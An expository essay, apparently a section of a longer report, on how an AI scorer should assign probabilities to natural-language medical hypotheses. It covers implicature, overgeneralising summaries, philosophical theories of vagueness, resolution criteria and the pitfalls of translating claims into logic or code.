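Readers often infer causes from a sentence about correlation. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people took "X is associated with Y" to imply that Y causes X, but took "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to imply that X causes Y. By this pattern, "insomnia is associated with depression" would suggest that depression causes insomnia, while "insomnia is associated with an increased risk of depression" would suggest that insomnia causes depression.

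In *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, Myint, Leek and Jager (2018) ran a randomised experiment in an online data analysis course. Adding an explanation to a description of an observational result increased the share of readers who took it as causal by 15.2 percentage points. An AI system may well print a plausible mechanism beside its hypothesis, which could have the same effect on its readers.

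Suppose the hypothesis is "coffee is linked to longer life", and the evidence is that coffee drinkers live longer because they tend to be richer. The scorer can correctly give the hypothesis a high posterior probability. If a randomised trial then finds that coffee doesn't affect lifespan, ordinary coffee drinkers still live longer, so the scorer has little reason to change that probability. But a reader who took up coffee to live longer would think the trial had refuted the hypothesis.

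"Patients improve if they take the full dose" makes no literal claim about patients who take half of it, but many readers will infer that patients improve only if they take the full dose. Linguists call this inference conditional perfection. If patients on half the dose also improve, that is evidence against the inferred hypothesis but not against the literal one.

The sentence "there is no evidence that the drug harms the liver" literally describes what researchers have found, but readers may take it to mean that the drug doesn't harm the liver. How strongly the literal claim supports that inference depends on how thoroughly researchers have looked for harm. If the drug damages the liver of one patient in 1,000, a trial of 20 patients has a 98 per cent chance of finding no damage. Finding none therefore gives a Bayes factor of only 1 / 0.98, or 1.02, in favour of a harmless drug, which is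 almost no evidence. The same sentence could describe a trial of 3,000 patients without damage, for which the Bayes factor would be about 20.

### What tests of models have found

In an early test, *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) asked models whether an indirect answer, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?", meant yes or no. Most kinds of model did much worse than people, but those whose training had included instructions for individual examples did significantly better. In 2023, Hu and colleagues compared people and models on a wider range of such inferences, and two studies of newer models reuse some of their material.

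In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up remark that cancels or weakens it. On "some" and "all", the best models matched people's perfect score. On implicatures from recorded conversations, people recognised 78 per cent and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60 per cent. All the other models, including GPT-5.4, did worse than chance.

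The perfect scores on "some" are weaker evidence than they seem, because two models also scored 100 per cent when the researchers removed the sentence and its context and asked only whether the inferred statement was true. "Not all places do this" is usually a safe guess from general knowledge. A scorer that passes such a test may be relying on its prior rather than its reading of "some", so the checker should include cases in which "all" is more plausible.

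Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied only how much each model reasoned and tested how it interpreted "some" and "or". For example, they asked whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. In 30 of 40 open models, more reasoning led to more literal readings of "some", "or" or both. In GPT-5, the share of answers that included the implied meaning fell by 20.6 percentage points for "some" and 18.8 for "or" between the lowest and highest reasoning settings.

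The researchers also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an answer. With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave the "not all" reading 35.8 per cent of the time. This rose to 52 per cent after 128 tokens of reasoning, then fell to 1.1 per cent by the end.

Two results make a general rule impossible. DeepSeek-V4 moved in the opposite direction, towards "not all", when it reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 21.2 points towards "not all" with yes-or-no questions but 5.1 points away from it with three options. The three-option question also asked what followed from the sentence rather than what the speaker believed, so the number of options may not explain the whole difference. A checker should therefore test the scorer at the reasoning setting it will use in practice and in more than one answer format.

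Scoring methods can also disagree. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "good" and "excellent", on small models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families. She compared the probability that a model gave to "The movie is not excellent" after "The movie is good" with its answer when asked whether the second sentence followed from the first. The two measures were weakly correlated, typically at 0.10 to 0.25. The Qwen2 models seldom favoured the implicature by the first measure and often favoured it by the second. Part of this disagreement may reflect style, since people rarely write those two sentences in a row.

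### Summaries that broaden the evidence

A scorer may also work from summaries of scientific papers, and a summary can change the scope of a finding before scoring begins. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for conclusions that had become broader in any of these ways:

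- a claim about a stated number or group became a generic
- a past-tense result moved into the present tense
- a description became a recommendation

One paper reported that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses and the 26 weeks.

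Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these kinds of broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries did, first with a plain request and then with an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

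Asking for accuracy made most of the models broaden their claims more often and, across the study, nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut those odds by 76 per cent. For the full articles, the odds were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and some may have been. They also tested models that companies have since replaced. The later survey suggests that the tendency persists in at least one newer model. When asked how best to report a significant finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people.

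An original abstract can also be an unsafe starting point. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used a language model to rate the strength of claims in different parts of articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts and conclusions tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections.

Broadening of this kind can make weak evidence look strong to a scorer. A trial in teenagers gives limited support to "the drug helps patients". If the summary also reads "the drug helps patients", the evidence matches the hypothesis word for word and the scorer will probably give it a high likelihood. The checker can look for this by scoring a sample of hypotheses twice, once with the summary and once with the paper's results section.

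### Rewriting the claim

The most direct fix is to state the scope in the sentence. Here are the hypotheses from this section, each rewritten to make one possible reading explicit.

| As written | Explicit version | Words before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Some patients improved | At least one patient improved, and possibly all did | 3, 9 |
| The drug helps patients | Of adults with high blood pressure who take the drug daily for six months, at least 60 in 100 have lower blood pressure at the end than they would have had without it | 4, 33 |
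| Coffee is linked to longer life | People who drink coffee live longer on average, whether or not coffee is the reason | 6, 15 |
| Patients improve if they take the full dose | Patients who take the full dose improve, and those who take less may improve too | 8, 15 |
| There is no evidence that the drug harms the liver | None of the 20 patients had liver damage, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm | 10, 19 |

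Together the explicit versions are nearly three times as long. Most of the added length is tolerable, but the blood-pressure sentence is hard to read, and a report with 50 hypotheses like it would lose many readers. If the dose and duration apply to every hypothesis, the report could print them once at the top. The number of patients who benefit should stay in the sentence, because generic statements are most ambiguous about that number.

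The rewrite has to express the meaning the reader needs. If the doctor wants to know whether the drug fails for anyone, the first sentence should become "some patients improved, but not all", which adds only three words. The new sentence is a different hypothesis from the literal one, so the system has to score it again.

Another repair is to state what the claim does not imply, for example by adding "This does not mean that coffee lengthens life". This keeps the original sentence short and readable but adds a sentence for each claim. It may not work on the scorer. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested follow-ups of the form "I'm not saying that…", and in most cases outside the "some" and "all" items, models still failed to lower their probability for every implicature. The checker should confirm that the added sentence changes the scorer's likelihoods in the intended direction.

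Hedging works less well than either repair. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, "might" and "the study suggests" made claims seem narrower but also lowered their credibility by 0.14 points. A scorer can also hardly test a claim that a drug "might" help, since nearly any result is compatible with it. The past tense made claims seem slightly narrower than the hedges did and raised credibility by 0.05 points, but it suits a report of a finished trial better than a hypothesis about future patients.

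Changing the scorer's instructions instead of the sentence would make no extra work for the reader, but the evidence that it helps is weak. When Kou and colleagues told Qwen3-8B what kind of interpretation the task required, its rate of "not all" and "not both" answers on one set of questions rose only from 1.2 to 3.5 per cent. Taking its answer after 128 tokens of reasoning raised the rate to 20.5 per cent, which would still leave most of the gap.

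Finally, the checker can ask the reader and the scorer what would make the hypothesis false. Read literally, "some patients improved" is false only if nobody improved, but on the doctor's reading it is also false if everyone did. For "coffee is linked to longer life", the checker can ask whether a trial in which coffee had no effect would refute the claim. This check doesn't lengthen the report, but it takes some of the reader's time for each hypothesis.

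The check works better with described results than with negated sentences, partly because models make mistakes with negation and partly because readers may reject both a generic sentence and its negation. If a drug helps 40 per cent of patients, for example, a reader may reject both "the drug helps patients" and "the drug does not help patients". A scorer whose two probabilities add up to 1 has to assign that case to one or the other. If the reader accepts neither sentence, the hypothesis should state a number.

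## Giving a probability to a vague hypothesis

A scorer that treats hypotheses as true or false doesn't work well when a reader rejects both a sentence and its negation. Bengio and colleagues' design relies on treating hypotheses this way, and they require in their 2026 paper that every valid statement describe "a determinate property of the world". Their example was rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

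On most days the example meets the requirement, because a downpour makes the sentence true and a clear sky makes it false. But a January day in Montreal might bring sleet, which is partly rain and partly ice, a fine mist that wets the pavement for ten minutes, or a shower that crosses the airport and misses the rest of the city. In these cases, even someone who knew the path of every drop could be unsure whether it had rained in Montreal.

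Bengio and colleagues also count as valid the statement that Yoshua prefers red to other colors. It has doubtful cases too, since a person can prefer red only slightly, or for cars but not for shirts.

One objection is that some claims, such as moral ones, may have no determinate truth value. The researchers reply that the design can record such a claim as something a person said, and whether the person said it is rarely in doubt. They add that their argument for the system's accuracy gives guarantees only for determinate claims. A doctor gains little from a variable for "a specialist said that the drug usually works", because she wants to know whether it does. The guarantees cover that question only if "the drug usually works" is determinate, and philosophers disagree about whether it is.

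### Borderline cases and the heap

The drug examples so far have given each doctor an exact threshold for "usually", such as 0.5 or 0.8, but real doctors seldom have one. A doctor who is sure that "usually" fits a drug that works in 80 of every 100 patients, and that it doesn't fit one that works in 50, will probably hesitate at 65. For her, 65 is a borderline case, where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

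Suppose the threshold for "usually" is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, and everyone knows the drug works 70 per cent of the time. The hypothesis still needs a probability, because the threshold is uncertain.

The sorites paradox, traditionally credited to Eubulides of Miletus and named after the Greek word for heap, shows why this is hard. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then a single grain must also be a heap, because removing grains one at a time eventually leaves only one. The same argument applies to the drug. A drug that cures 100 patients out of 100 usually works. If a drug that cures n patients out of 100 usually works, then so does one that cures n − 1. Applying this rule a hundred times leads to the conclusion that a drug that cures nobody usually works.

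Each theory of vagueness finds a different fault in this argument, and each leads to a different rule for assigning probabilities.

### A sharp line that nobody can find

According to epistemicism, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, an exact success rate separates drugs that usually work from drugs that don't, but people cannot discover it. One step of the argument is therefore false, perhaps the one from 68 to 67, though nobody can tell which. On this view, vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Every sentence about the drug is true or false, so the ordinary rules of probability apply, which suits the Scientist AI design.

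The probability that the drug usually works is the probability that the threshold is no higher than 0.7:

(0.7 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 2/3

The calculation assumes an even spread of thresholds, which doesn't follow from epistemicism. But the calculation explains why the sorites is tempting. Each of the 30 steps from 80 down to 50 has only a 1 in 30 chance of being false, so each is about 97 per cent likely to be true, although the chance that all 30 are true is zero.

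Hartry Field sets out a short argument for a hidden line in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, using the example of a man who may or may not be rich. Applied to the drug, the argument is that the drug either usually works or doesn't. If it usually works, then it is a fact that it does, and if it doesn't, then it is a fact that it doesn't, so either way there is a fact about whether it usually works.

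Field finds the conclusion "beyond belief". He thinks it blurs the difference between questions whose answers we cannot learn and questions that have no answer. Physicists rely on that difference. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were simultaneous in an absolute sense, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify. There may also be facts about the inside of a black hole that no one can ever learn. To Field, whether a moderately wealthy man counts as rich seems a different sort of question.

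Some epistemicists reply that learning about the black hole is only physically impossible, while learning the exact line for "rich" is conceptually impossible. Field answers that if a sharp line exists, our inability to detect it looks like a limitation of human faculties, much as in the black hole case. A checker can use the epistemicist's arithmetic without believing in a sharp line, as long as she remembers that somebody chose the spread of thresholds that produces the 2/3.

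### Every acceptable way of drawing the line

Kit Fine and Hans Kamp developed another answer in 1975, now called supervaluationism. On this view, a sentence is determinately true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words exact (every "precisification"), determinately false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. "The drug usually works" is determinately true of a drug that works 85 per cent of the time. For a drug that works 70 per cent of the time, the sentence is true with a threshold of 0.6 and false with a threshold of 0.75, so it is indeterminate.

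Each precisification makes a different step in the sorites false, so a supervaluationist can reject the argument without naming the faulty step. She can also accept "either the drug usually works or it doesn't", which is true wherever the line is drawn, while denying that either half is determinately true. In the argument for a hidden line, she rejects the inference from "the drug usually works" to "it is a determinate fact that it does".

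This theory gives no single probability that the 70 per cent drug usually works. With the threshold at 0.6 the probability is 1, and with the threshold at 0.75 it is 0. A report could only state the bounds, 0 and 1, which would be accurate but no use to a doctor. Kamp suggested giving weights to the precisifications and adding up the weights of those on which a sentence is true. With even weights, the total for this sentence is again 2/3.

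Field's main objection is that the account is circular. An acceptable precisification of "rich" has to include everyone who is determinately rich and exclude everyone who is determinately not, so the account cannot use acceptable precisifications to explain what "determinately" means. This matters less to a checker, who can ask doctors which thresholds they would tolerate, but she will find no sharp limit. If some doctors hesitate over whether 0.82 is a reasonable threshold, the upper end of the range is itself vague, and the bounds she reports depend on where she cut it off.

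### Truth that comes in degrees

A third kind of theory allows a sentence to be partly true. The philosopher Nicholas Smith, as Williams (2011) explains in a review of his book, defines a word such as "bald" as vague if sentences applying it to two people with very similar hair are always very close in how true they are. A vague phrase such as "usually works" therefore cannot be wholly true of a drug that cures 68 per cent of patients and wholly false of one that cures 67 per cent.

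If the degree of truth rises steadily from 0 at a success rate of 50 per cent to 1 at 80 per cent, "the drug usually works" is true to degree 2/3 for the drug with a 70 per cent success rate. Each step of the sorites is then almost entirely true, because on a common rule an "if" sentence falls short of full truth only by the drop in truth from its first half to its second, which here is 1/30. Over 30 steps, these small losses add up to 1.

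The number is the same as before, but it combines with other numbers differently. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, explains that most degree theories give "P and Q" the lower of the degrees of truth of P and Q. The negation, "the drug does not usually work", is true to degree 1/3. So "the drug usually works and does not usually work" is also true to degree 1/3, whereas an epistemicist gives it a probability of 0. Smith defines logical consequence in a way that keeps the classical rules of inference, though contradictions can be partly true.

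People do say "well, it does and it doesn't" about borderline cases, which supports the rule. A checker who ran the contradiction test on a scorer that follows this rule would mark it as incoherent, even though many philosophers defend the rule.

The rule also matters for hypotheses that contain several vague phrases. Suppose each part of "the drug usually works, acts quickly and costs little" is true to degree 0.5. The whole sentence gets 0.5 if it takes the lowest degree of its parts, but it would get 0.125 if the parts had independent probabilities of 0.5. Dorothy Edgington developed a version of the theory in which degrees of truth combine as probabilities do, so contradictions get 0. Her version gives a checker the same numbers as weighted supervaluationism and epistemicism, although the numbers measure something different in each theory.

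Usually nobody knows a drug's exact success rate, so a scorer has to deal with ignorance and vagueness together. Smith proposed that a person's degree of belief in a sentence should be its expected degree of truth, meaning the average of its degrees of truth in the situations she considers possible, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. Keefe illustrates this with a man who may have either of two heights. For the drug, suppose that the rate is equally likely to be 60 or 75 per cent. "Usually works" is true to degree 1/3 at 60 and 5/6 at 75, so the degree of belief is

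0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 5/6 = 0.58

If the doctor gives the lower rate a probability of 0.8, the result falls to 0.43. An epistemicist who averaged over thresholds and rates would get the same two figures.

Keefe argues that Smith's formula gives the wrong account of belief. In her example, Bob and Cam both know how tall Tek is, but Bob is a little readier than Cam to call him tall. Because neither is uncertain about Tek's height, the formula gives both the same degree of belief, equal to the degree to which "Tek is tall" is true. Keefe considers the reply that ordinary probability also relies on objective truth values. She answers that people can ordinarily still differ because each gives her own weights to the possible situations, but Bob and Cam have no such weights left to differ over. The checker will face the same problem when two doctors agree that the drug works 70 per cent of the time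 but only one is comfortable saying it "usually" works. A single degree of truth for the sentence would misdescribe what at least one of them believes.

Smith still wants a single number because someone facing a dog that may be dangerous cannot tend both strongly and weakly to act as if it is. She either backs away slowly or runs. Keefe replies that tendencies to act are messier than this, and that one action does not prove that a single degree of belief lies behind it. She doubts that a theory of vagueness can give a systematic account of degrees of belief at all. Likewise, a doctor must eventually either prescribe a drug or not, but a probability of 0.6 from a small trial gives her a reason to wait for more data that a 0.6 based on the word "usually" does not.

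### Beliefs that do not follow the probability rules

Stephen Schiffer takes this difference as a sign that there are two kinds of partial belief. The ordinary kind, about matters such as whether a coin landed heads, obeys the rules of probability, but the kind that vagueness produces doesn't. Field (2016), in *Vagueness, partial belief, and logic*, discusses Schiffer's claims that vagueness is a psychological phenomenon and that it is indeterminate whether classical logic applies where vagueness matters. On Schiffer's view, a report would give two figures, one for how sure the scorer is about the drug and another for how well the word fits.

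Field's own rule departs further from ordinary probability. As Andrew Bacon summarises it, someone who is certain that P is borderline should have a degree of belief of 0 in both P and its negation. One way to get this result is to set the degree of belief in a sentence equal to the probability that it is determinately true. For the 70 per cent drug, "usually works" and "does not usually work" then both get 0, although "it either does or doesn't" still gets 1. Under this rule, a low degree of belief in a claim no longer implies a high degree of belief in its opposite.

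Bacon rejects the rule. He also rejects the related claim that someone certain that a sentence is higher-order borderline should have the same attitude to it as someone certain that it is simply borderline.

A reader who doesn't know about this rule will badly misunderstand its output, taking "The drug usually works: 0 per cent" to mean that the drug fails.

### The rules side by side

For the drug that everyone knows to work 70 per cent of the time, the rules give these figures.

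| Rule | Usually works | Does not usually work | Both at once | One or the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Supervaluationism, without weights | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Degrees of truth, with the lowest degree for "and" and the highest for "or" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Field's rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In practice the success rate is uncertain too. For the trial with 14 successes in 20, we now drop the rival hypothesis of a coin toss and assume that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally probable beforehand. After the trial, the probability that the rate is above 0.5 is 0.96, and the probability that it is above 0.8 is 0.11. Averaging over all thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8 gives a probability of 0.60 that the drug usually works.

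| Rule | Usually works | Does not usually work | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Supervaluationism, without weights | 0.11 to 0.96 | 0.04 to 0.89 | 0 |
| Expected degree of truth | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Field's rule | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0 |

The 0.24 is how true the contradiction is, averaged over the possible success rates. It is lower than 0.40 because the contradiction is false at any rate outside the borderline range.

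A larger trial with the same proportion of successes, say 1,400 in 2,000, would leave almost no doubt about the rate. The averaged probability would move from 0.60 to 0.67 and stay there no matter how many more patients joined. The supervaluationist's bounds would widen to 0 and 1. A statistician who expects intervals to shrink as data accumulate could easily mistake the widening for a bug.

The most useful report for the doctor probably borrows from Field. After the small trial, there is an 11 per cent chance that the drug meets the strictest reasonable threshold, a 4 per cent chance that it misses the most lenient one, and an 85 per cent chance that it falls in between, where the answer depends on how she uses the word. The report should also print the estimated success rate. Unlike the single figure of 0.60, these figures separate the uncertainty remaining after the trial from the vagueness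 of the word.

Bengio and colleagues describe using their Predictor as a classifier, which would again hide the difference between missing evidence and vague wording. The classifier returns "True" if the probability is close enough to 1, "False" if it is close enough to 0, and "Unknown" otherwise. It would return "Unknown" for both an untested drug and a thoroughly tested borderline drug, although a trial could resolve only the first case.

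### Finding the rule that a scorer follows

A language model has no built-in theory of vagueness, but a checker can find out which rule its numbers resemble. She describes a drug that works in exactly 70 of every 100 patients and asks the model, in separate conversations, for the probability of each of the four sentences in the first table. A model that returns 0.67, 0.33 and 0 for the first three is spreading its probability over thresholds. If the third answer is near 0.33, she should not multiply the model's answers as if they were ordinary probabilities.

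A scorer may instead return 0.98 for "usually works". It then has a fairly definite threshold for "usually", somewhere below 0.7, however it defines the word. This is fine if the doctors use the same threshold. If half of them would hesitate, 0.98 does not reflect their hesitation, and she should measure the scorer's threshold by varying the success rate.

Scores from real trials mix the two sources of doubt, so she also asks for the posterior after 14 successes in 20, 140 in 200 and 1,400 in 2,000. If the answers climb towards 1 or fall towards 0, the scorer has a definite threshold and its uncertainty was only about the drug. If they settle in the middle, it treats the word as vague. A scorer that gives 0.6 for all three trials may be ignoring their size. She can check by trying 400 successes in 2,000, which should bring the probability close to 0.

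### Letting the evidence choose the reading

A scorer can also treat the choice of reading as one more unknown for the data to settle. It might begin with even odds between the loose reading of "usually" (rates above 0.5) and the strict one (rates above 0.8), assume that the hypothesis is true, and look at the trial with 14 successes in 20. Using the two likelihoods worked out earlier, the probability of the loose reading rises to

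0.0915 / (0.0915 + 0.0258) = 0.78

After the trial, the scorer assigns a fairly high probability to "usually" meaning "more than half the time", even though nobody used the word in that trial.

The arithmetic correctly answers a different question. If somebody had drawn the drug's success rate at random from one of two ranges, the trial would be good evidence about which range it was. It is no evidence about what doctors mean by "usually", because they would mean the same thing if the trial had gone differently. Yet the scorer would give the loose reading a probability of 99.5 per cent after ten successes in 20, and 33 per cent after 18. It could therefore read "usually" in two senses within one report on two drugs. After 140 successes in 200, it would give the loose reading 99.9 per cent, still with no data on how doctors use the word.

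This also protects the hypothesis from refutation. When results disappoint, the sentence takes on a weaker meaning that fits them. A doctor who reads it strictly should then lose confidence, but sees a probability computed mostly for the weaker meaning.

A pooled likelihood can hide the same mistake, since the program never reports which reading carries more weight. Averaging the two readings' likelihoods gives 0.0587. The posterior is 0.61 against the coin toss at even prior odds. This is higher than 0.56, the average of the two readings' separate posteriors, because the reading that fits the data better counts for more.

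Evidence about how people use a word can be a good reason to change the weights. Suppose a doctor who knows how well a drug works says it "usually works". Her choice of words is evidence about both the drug and her threshold for "usually". Linguists have extended the Rational Speech Acts model to such cases by letting the listener infer the threshold and the facts together.

In a small example, three kinds of drug are equally common, with success rates of 40, 70 and 90 per cent. The threshold is either 0.5 or 0.8, with equal probability. The doctor can say "it usually works" or say nothing, and she favours whichever would make a literal listener more confident of the right kind of drug. With a threshold of 0.5, she uses the sentence with probability 0.6 for both the 70 and the 90 per cent drug. With a threshold of 0.8, she uses it with probability 0.75 for the 90 per cent drug and never for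 the others. A listener who hears the sentence should give a probability of 0.62 to the lower threshold and 0.69 to the 90 per cent drug.

The result depends on how common each kind of drug is. If 70 per cent of drugs were of the best kind, 20 per cent of the middle kind and 10 per cent of the worst, the lower threshold would have a probability of only 0.53. These proportions can legitimately affect the reading, because speakers know roughly how well drugs work and choose their words accordingly. The trial of the drug under test can't, because the hypothesis was in use before the results existed.

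Bengio and colleagues fix a statement's meaning using observations that include paraphrases, translations and measurements. Paraphrases and translations are evidence about what a vague word means, while measurements of one drug are evidence about that drug. A scorer should therefore use the word's usage to set the weights on its possible readings before it receives the trial data, and keep those weights fixed while it scores. Bengio and colleagues' condition of semantic coverage also supports this, since no number of recovered patients deductively rules out the strict sense of "usually".

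### Replacing the word with resolution criteria

People who run forecasting tournaments and prediction markets must eventually declare each question true or false, so they reduce vagueness by attaching resolution criteria, which specify the measurement, source and date that will decide the answer. For the rain in Montreal, the criteria might be that the weather station at the city's main airport records at least 0.2 millimetres of rain from midnight to midnight local time. They would also have to cover what happens if the gauge breaks. A forecaster who says 30 per cent then knows what would make her right, and a scorer can assign a probability to a claim that is either true or false. A formal definition in logic or code removes vagueness in much the same way.

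For the drug, the criterion might be that at least 70 per cent of patients recover within four weeks in a trial of 1,000 adults. "Recover" needs its own criterion, such as a score on a symptom scale. The new hypothesis is much easier to score and refute, and two people who disagree about "usually" can agree on whether it came true.

However, the criteria define a different question from the one the doctor asked. Rain that floods the old port but misses the airport, for example, counts as no rain. A threshold that suits one reader can also mislead another. If the criterion for the drug were a true success rate above 0.65, the hypothesis would have a probability of 0.64 after the trial of 20 patients, close to the 0.60 that came from averaging over thresholds. For a doctor who reserves "usually" for rates of 0.8 and above, the right probability is 0.11.

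Criteria also tend to replace the thing a word refers to with a measurement of it. A drug with a true success rate of 69 per cent has about a one in four chance of meeting a 70 per cent criterion in a trial of 1,000 patients. Anyone who profits from the outcome also has a reason to manipulate the measurement, for example by recruiting patients who were likely to recover anyway.

Another way to resolve the question is to have eleven doctors study the final results and vote on whether the drug usually works. This keeps the word "usually", with its borderline cases, and still produces a yes or a no, but it turns the hypothesis into a prediction about a vote. Suppose that each doctor independently has a two in three chance of saying yes to a 70 per cent drug. The chance that a majority says yes is then 88 per cent with eleven doctors and 74 per cent with three. A reader who took the 88 per cent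 for the share of doctors who agree would overestimate it. The scorer would also be predicting what people will say about the drug, which Bengio and colleagues separate from the claim itself.

Readers may forget the criteria or never see them. If a report prints "the drug usually works: 64 per cent" above a footnote defining "usually" as a success rate above 0.65, many doctors will read only the first line. It is safer to replace "usually works" with "works in more than 65 per cent of patients". The checker can then test the criterion with the doctors, as she did the original wording, using a few cases where the two are likely to differ, such as a drug that works in 68 per cent of patients. If most doctors disagree with the criterion about a case, she can move the threshold before anyone sees a score.

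Some vague claims, such as "the treatment is humane" or "the side effects are tolerable", have no obvious measurement. A criterion such as "fewer than 5 per cent of patients stop taking the drug" captures only part of what a patient means by "tolerable". People also stop taking drugs because of cost, or keep taking one that makes them miserable out of fear. In such cases the checker may do better to keep the vague sentence, report the range of probabilities over its reasonable readings, and print the measurable claim beside it as a separate hypothesis with its own probability.

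## Translating the hypothesis into logic or code and checking the translation

A claim such as "more than 65 per cent of patients recover within four weeks" is exact enough to write as a formula or a few lines of code. This translation is called formalisation. Once the hypothesis is a program, anyone who runs it on the same records gets the same likelihood. If the hypothesis is a mathematical statement, a person or an AI system can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which the computer checks every step. A false step almost never passes this check.

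No program can confirm that the formula means the same as the sentence. Proving this would require an exact version of the sentence to compare with the formula, and the formula is supposed to be that exact version. A person has to read both and judge whether they match.

A report will usually print the sentence, while its probability belongs to the code, so the doctor and the scorer can still differ.

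### Hypotheses that become programs

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) models how people learn a concept from a few examples. For concepts about numbers, a language model proposes up to 100 candidates in English, such as "powers of two", and translates each one into Python. The system then runs the code on the numbers from 1 to 100 to list each candidate's members.

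If the examples are drawn at random from the concept, each has a probability of 1 divided by the number of members in the concept (Ellis also allows for a little noise). For the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, "even numbers" has a likelihood of (1/50)⁴ because it has 50 members. "Powers of two" has seven members, from 1 to 64, so its likelihood is (1/7)⁴, about 2,600 times higher.

Code for "power of two" must either include or exclude 1. Mathematicians count 1 as a power of two, but many people would start the list at 2. Excluding 1 leaves the concept with six members instead of seven, which makes the likelihood of the same four examples 1.85 times as high, even though 1 is not among them.

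Ellis compared the system with data from 1,596 people, who had learned 112 concepts about coloured shapes by sorting the shapes and getting feedback. After Ellis tuned the prior on human judgements, the system explained 81 per cent of the variation in people's answers and came within 3 per cent of their accuracy. GPT-4 alone did worse on both measures.

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) applied a similar method to Zendo, a game where a player tries to discover a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks. The player sees one arrangement that follows the rule, then builds seven more and learns whether each one follows it. Finally, the player judges whether eight new arrangements follow the rule. GPT-4 Turbo proposed rules in English, and GPT-3.5 translated them into code, which the system ran on each arrangement.

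People judged 5.26 of the eight arrangements correctly on average, and a language model working alone judged 4.60 correctly. The full system scored 6.55 when it treated rules as strict and 5.35, close to the human score, when it allowed rules to have exceptions. The version that allowed exceptions explained 57 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for the strict version. The paper suggests that people look for rules that mostly hold, because few regularities in the world are perfect.

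Allowing exceptions also changes the effect of a bad translation. Suppose the hidden rule is "the majority of blocks is red" and the generator proposes exactly that sentence, but the code tests whether at least half the blocks are red. The player builds an arrangement of two red blocks and two blue ones and learns that it breaks the rule. Under strict rules, the code gives this observation a probability of zero, so the system drops the correct sentence. If the system expects a rule to fail in 10 per cent of cases, the observation has a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9, so the error lowers the sentence's likelihood by a factor of nine. The system may then keep the correct sentence with the faulty code still attached.

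*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from the same line of work. Each of its hypotheses pairs an English description with a Python program. A short description has a high prior, and the likelihood depends on how well the program fits the examples. On 250 procedures for transforming lists of numbers, the system matched people's accuracy far better with five proposals than an earlier custom-built search did with up to 500,000 programs.

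When a hypothesis is a sentence paired with a program, its posterior combines a prior for the sentence with a likelihood for the program. This is valid only if the sentence and the program mean the same thing. For example, "The drug works" gets a high prior because it is three words long, but its program might contain five conditions on dose and age that would take 40 words to describe. The posterior would then combine the prior of a simple claim with the fit of a complicated one, and the resulting probability would not apply to either claim.

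These comparisons show that the systems generalise from examples somewhat as people do, but they do not test the translations, because the people sorted numbers and shapes and never read the systems' sentences. A direct test would give people the English rule, ask them to sort the arrangements by it, and compare their answers with the code's output. Ellis acknowledges that natural language is usually ambiguous and that translating it into Python only deferred the problem.

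### How translations go wrong

Most errors look harmless on the page. Each row below pairs a sentence with a plausible but faulty formula, described in words.

| Error | Sentence | What the formula requires | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Patients who finish the course recover | All patients recover | A patient stops after two days and stays ill |
| Wrong quantifier scope | For every patient, some drug helps | One drug helps every patient | Three patients each need a different drug |
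| Wrong connective | Everyone who takes the drug recovers | Everyone takes the drug and recovers | A healthy person never takes it |
| Empty premise | The drug has been taken, and everyone who took it recovered | Nobody took the drug and stayed ill | Nobody took it |
| Missing brackets | The patient recovers or improves, and does not relapse | The patient recovers, or else improves without relapsing | A patient recovers and then relapses |
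| Truncated subtraction | Equally many patients died on the drug and on the placebo | Deaths on the drug minus deaths on the placebo equals 0 | Five died on the drug and eight on the placebo |
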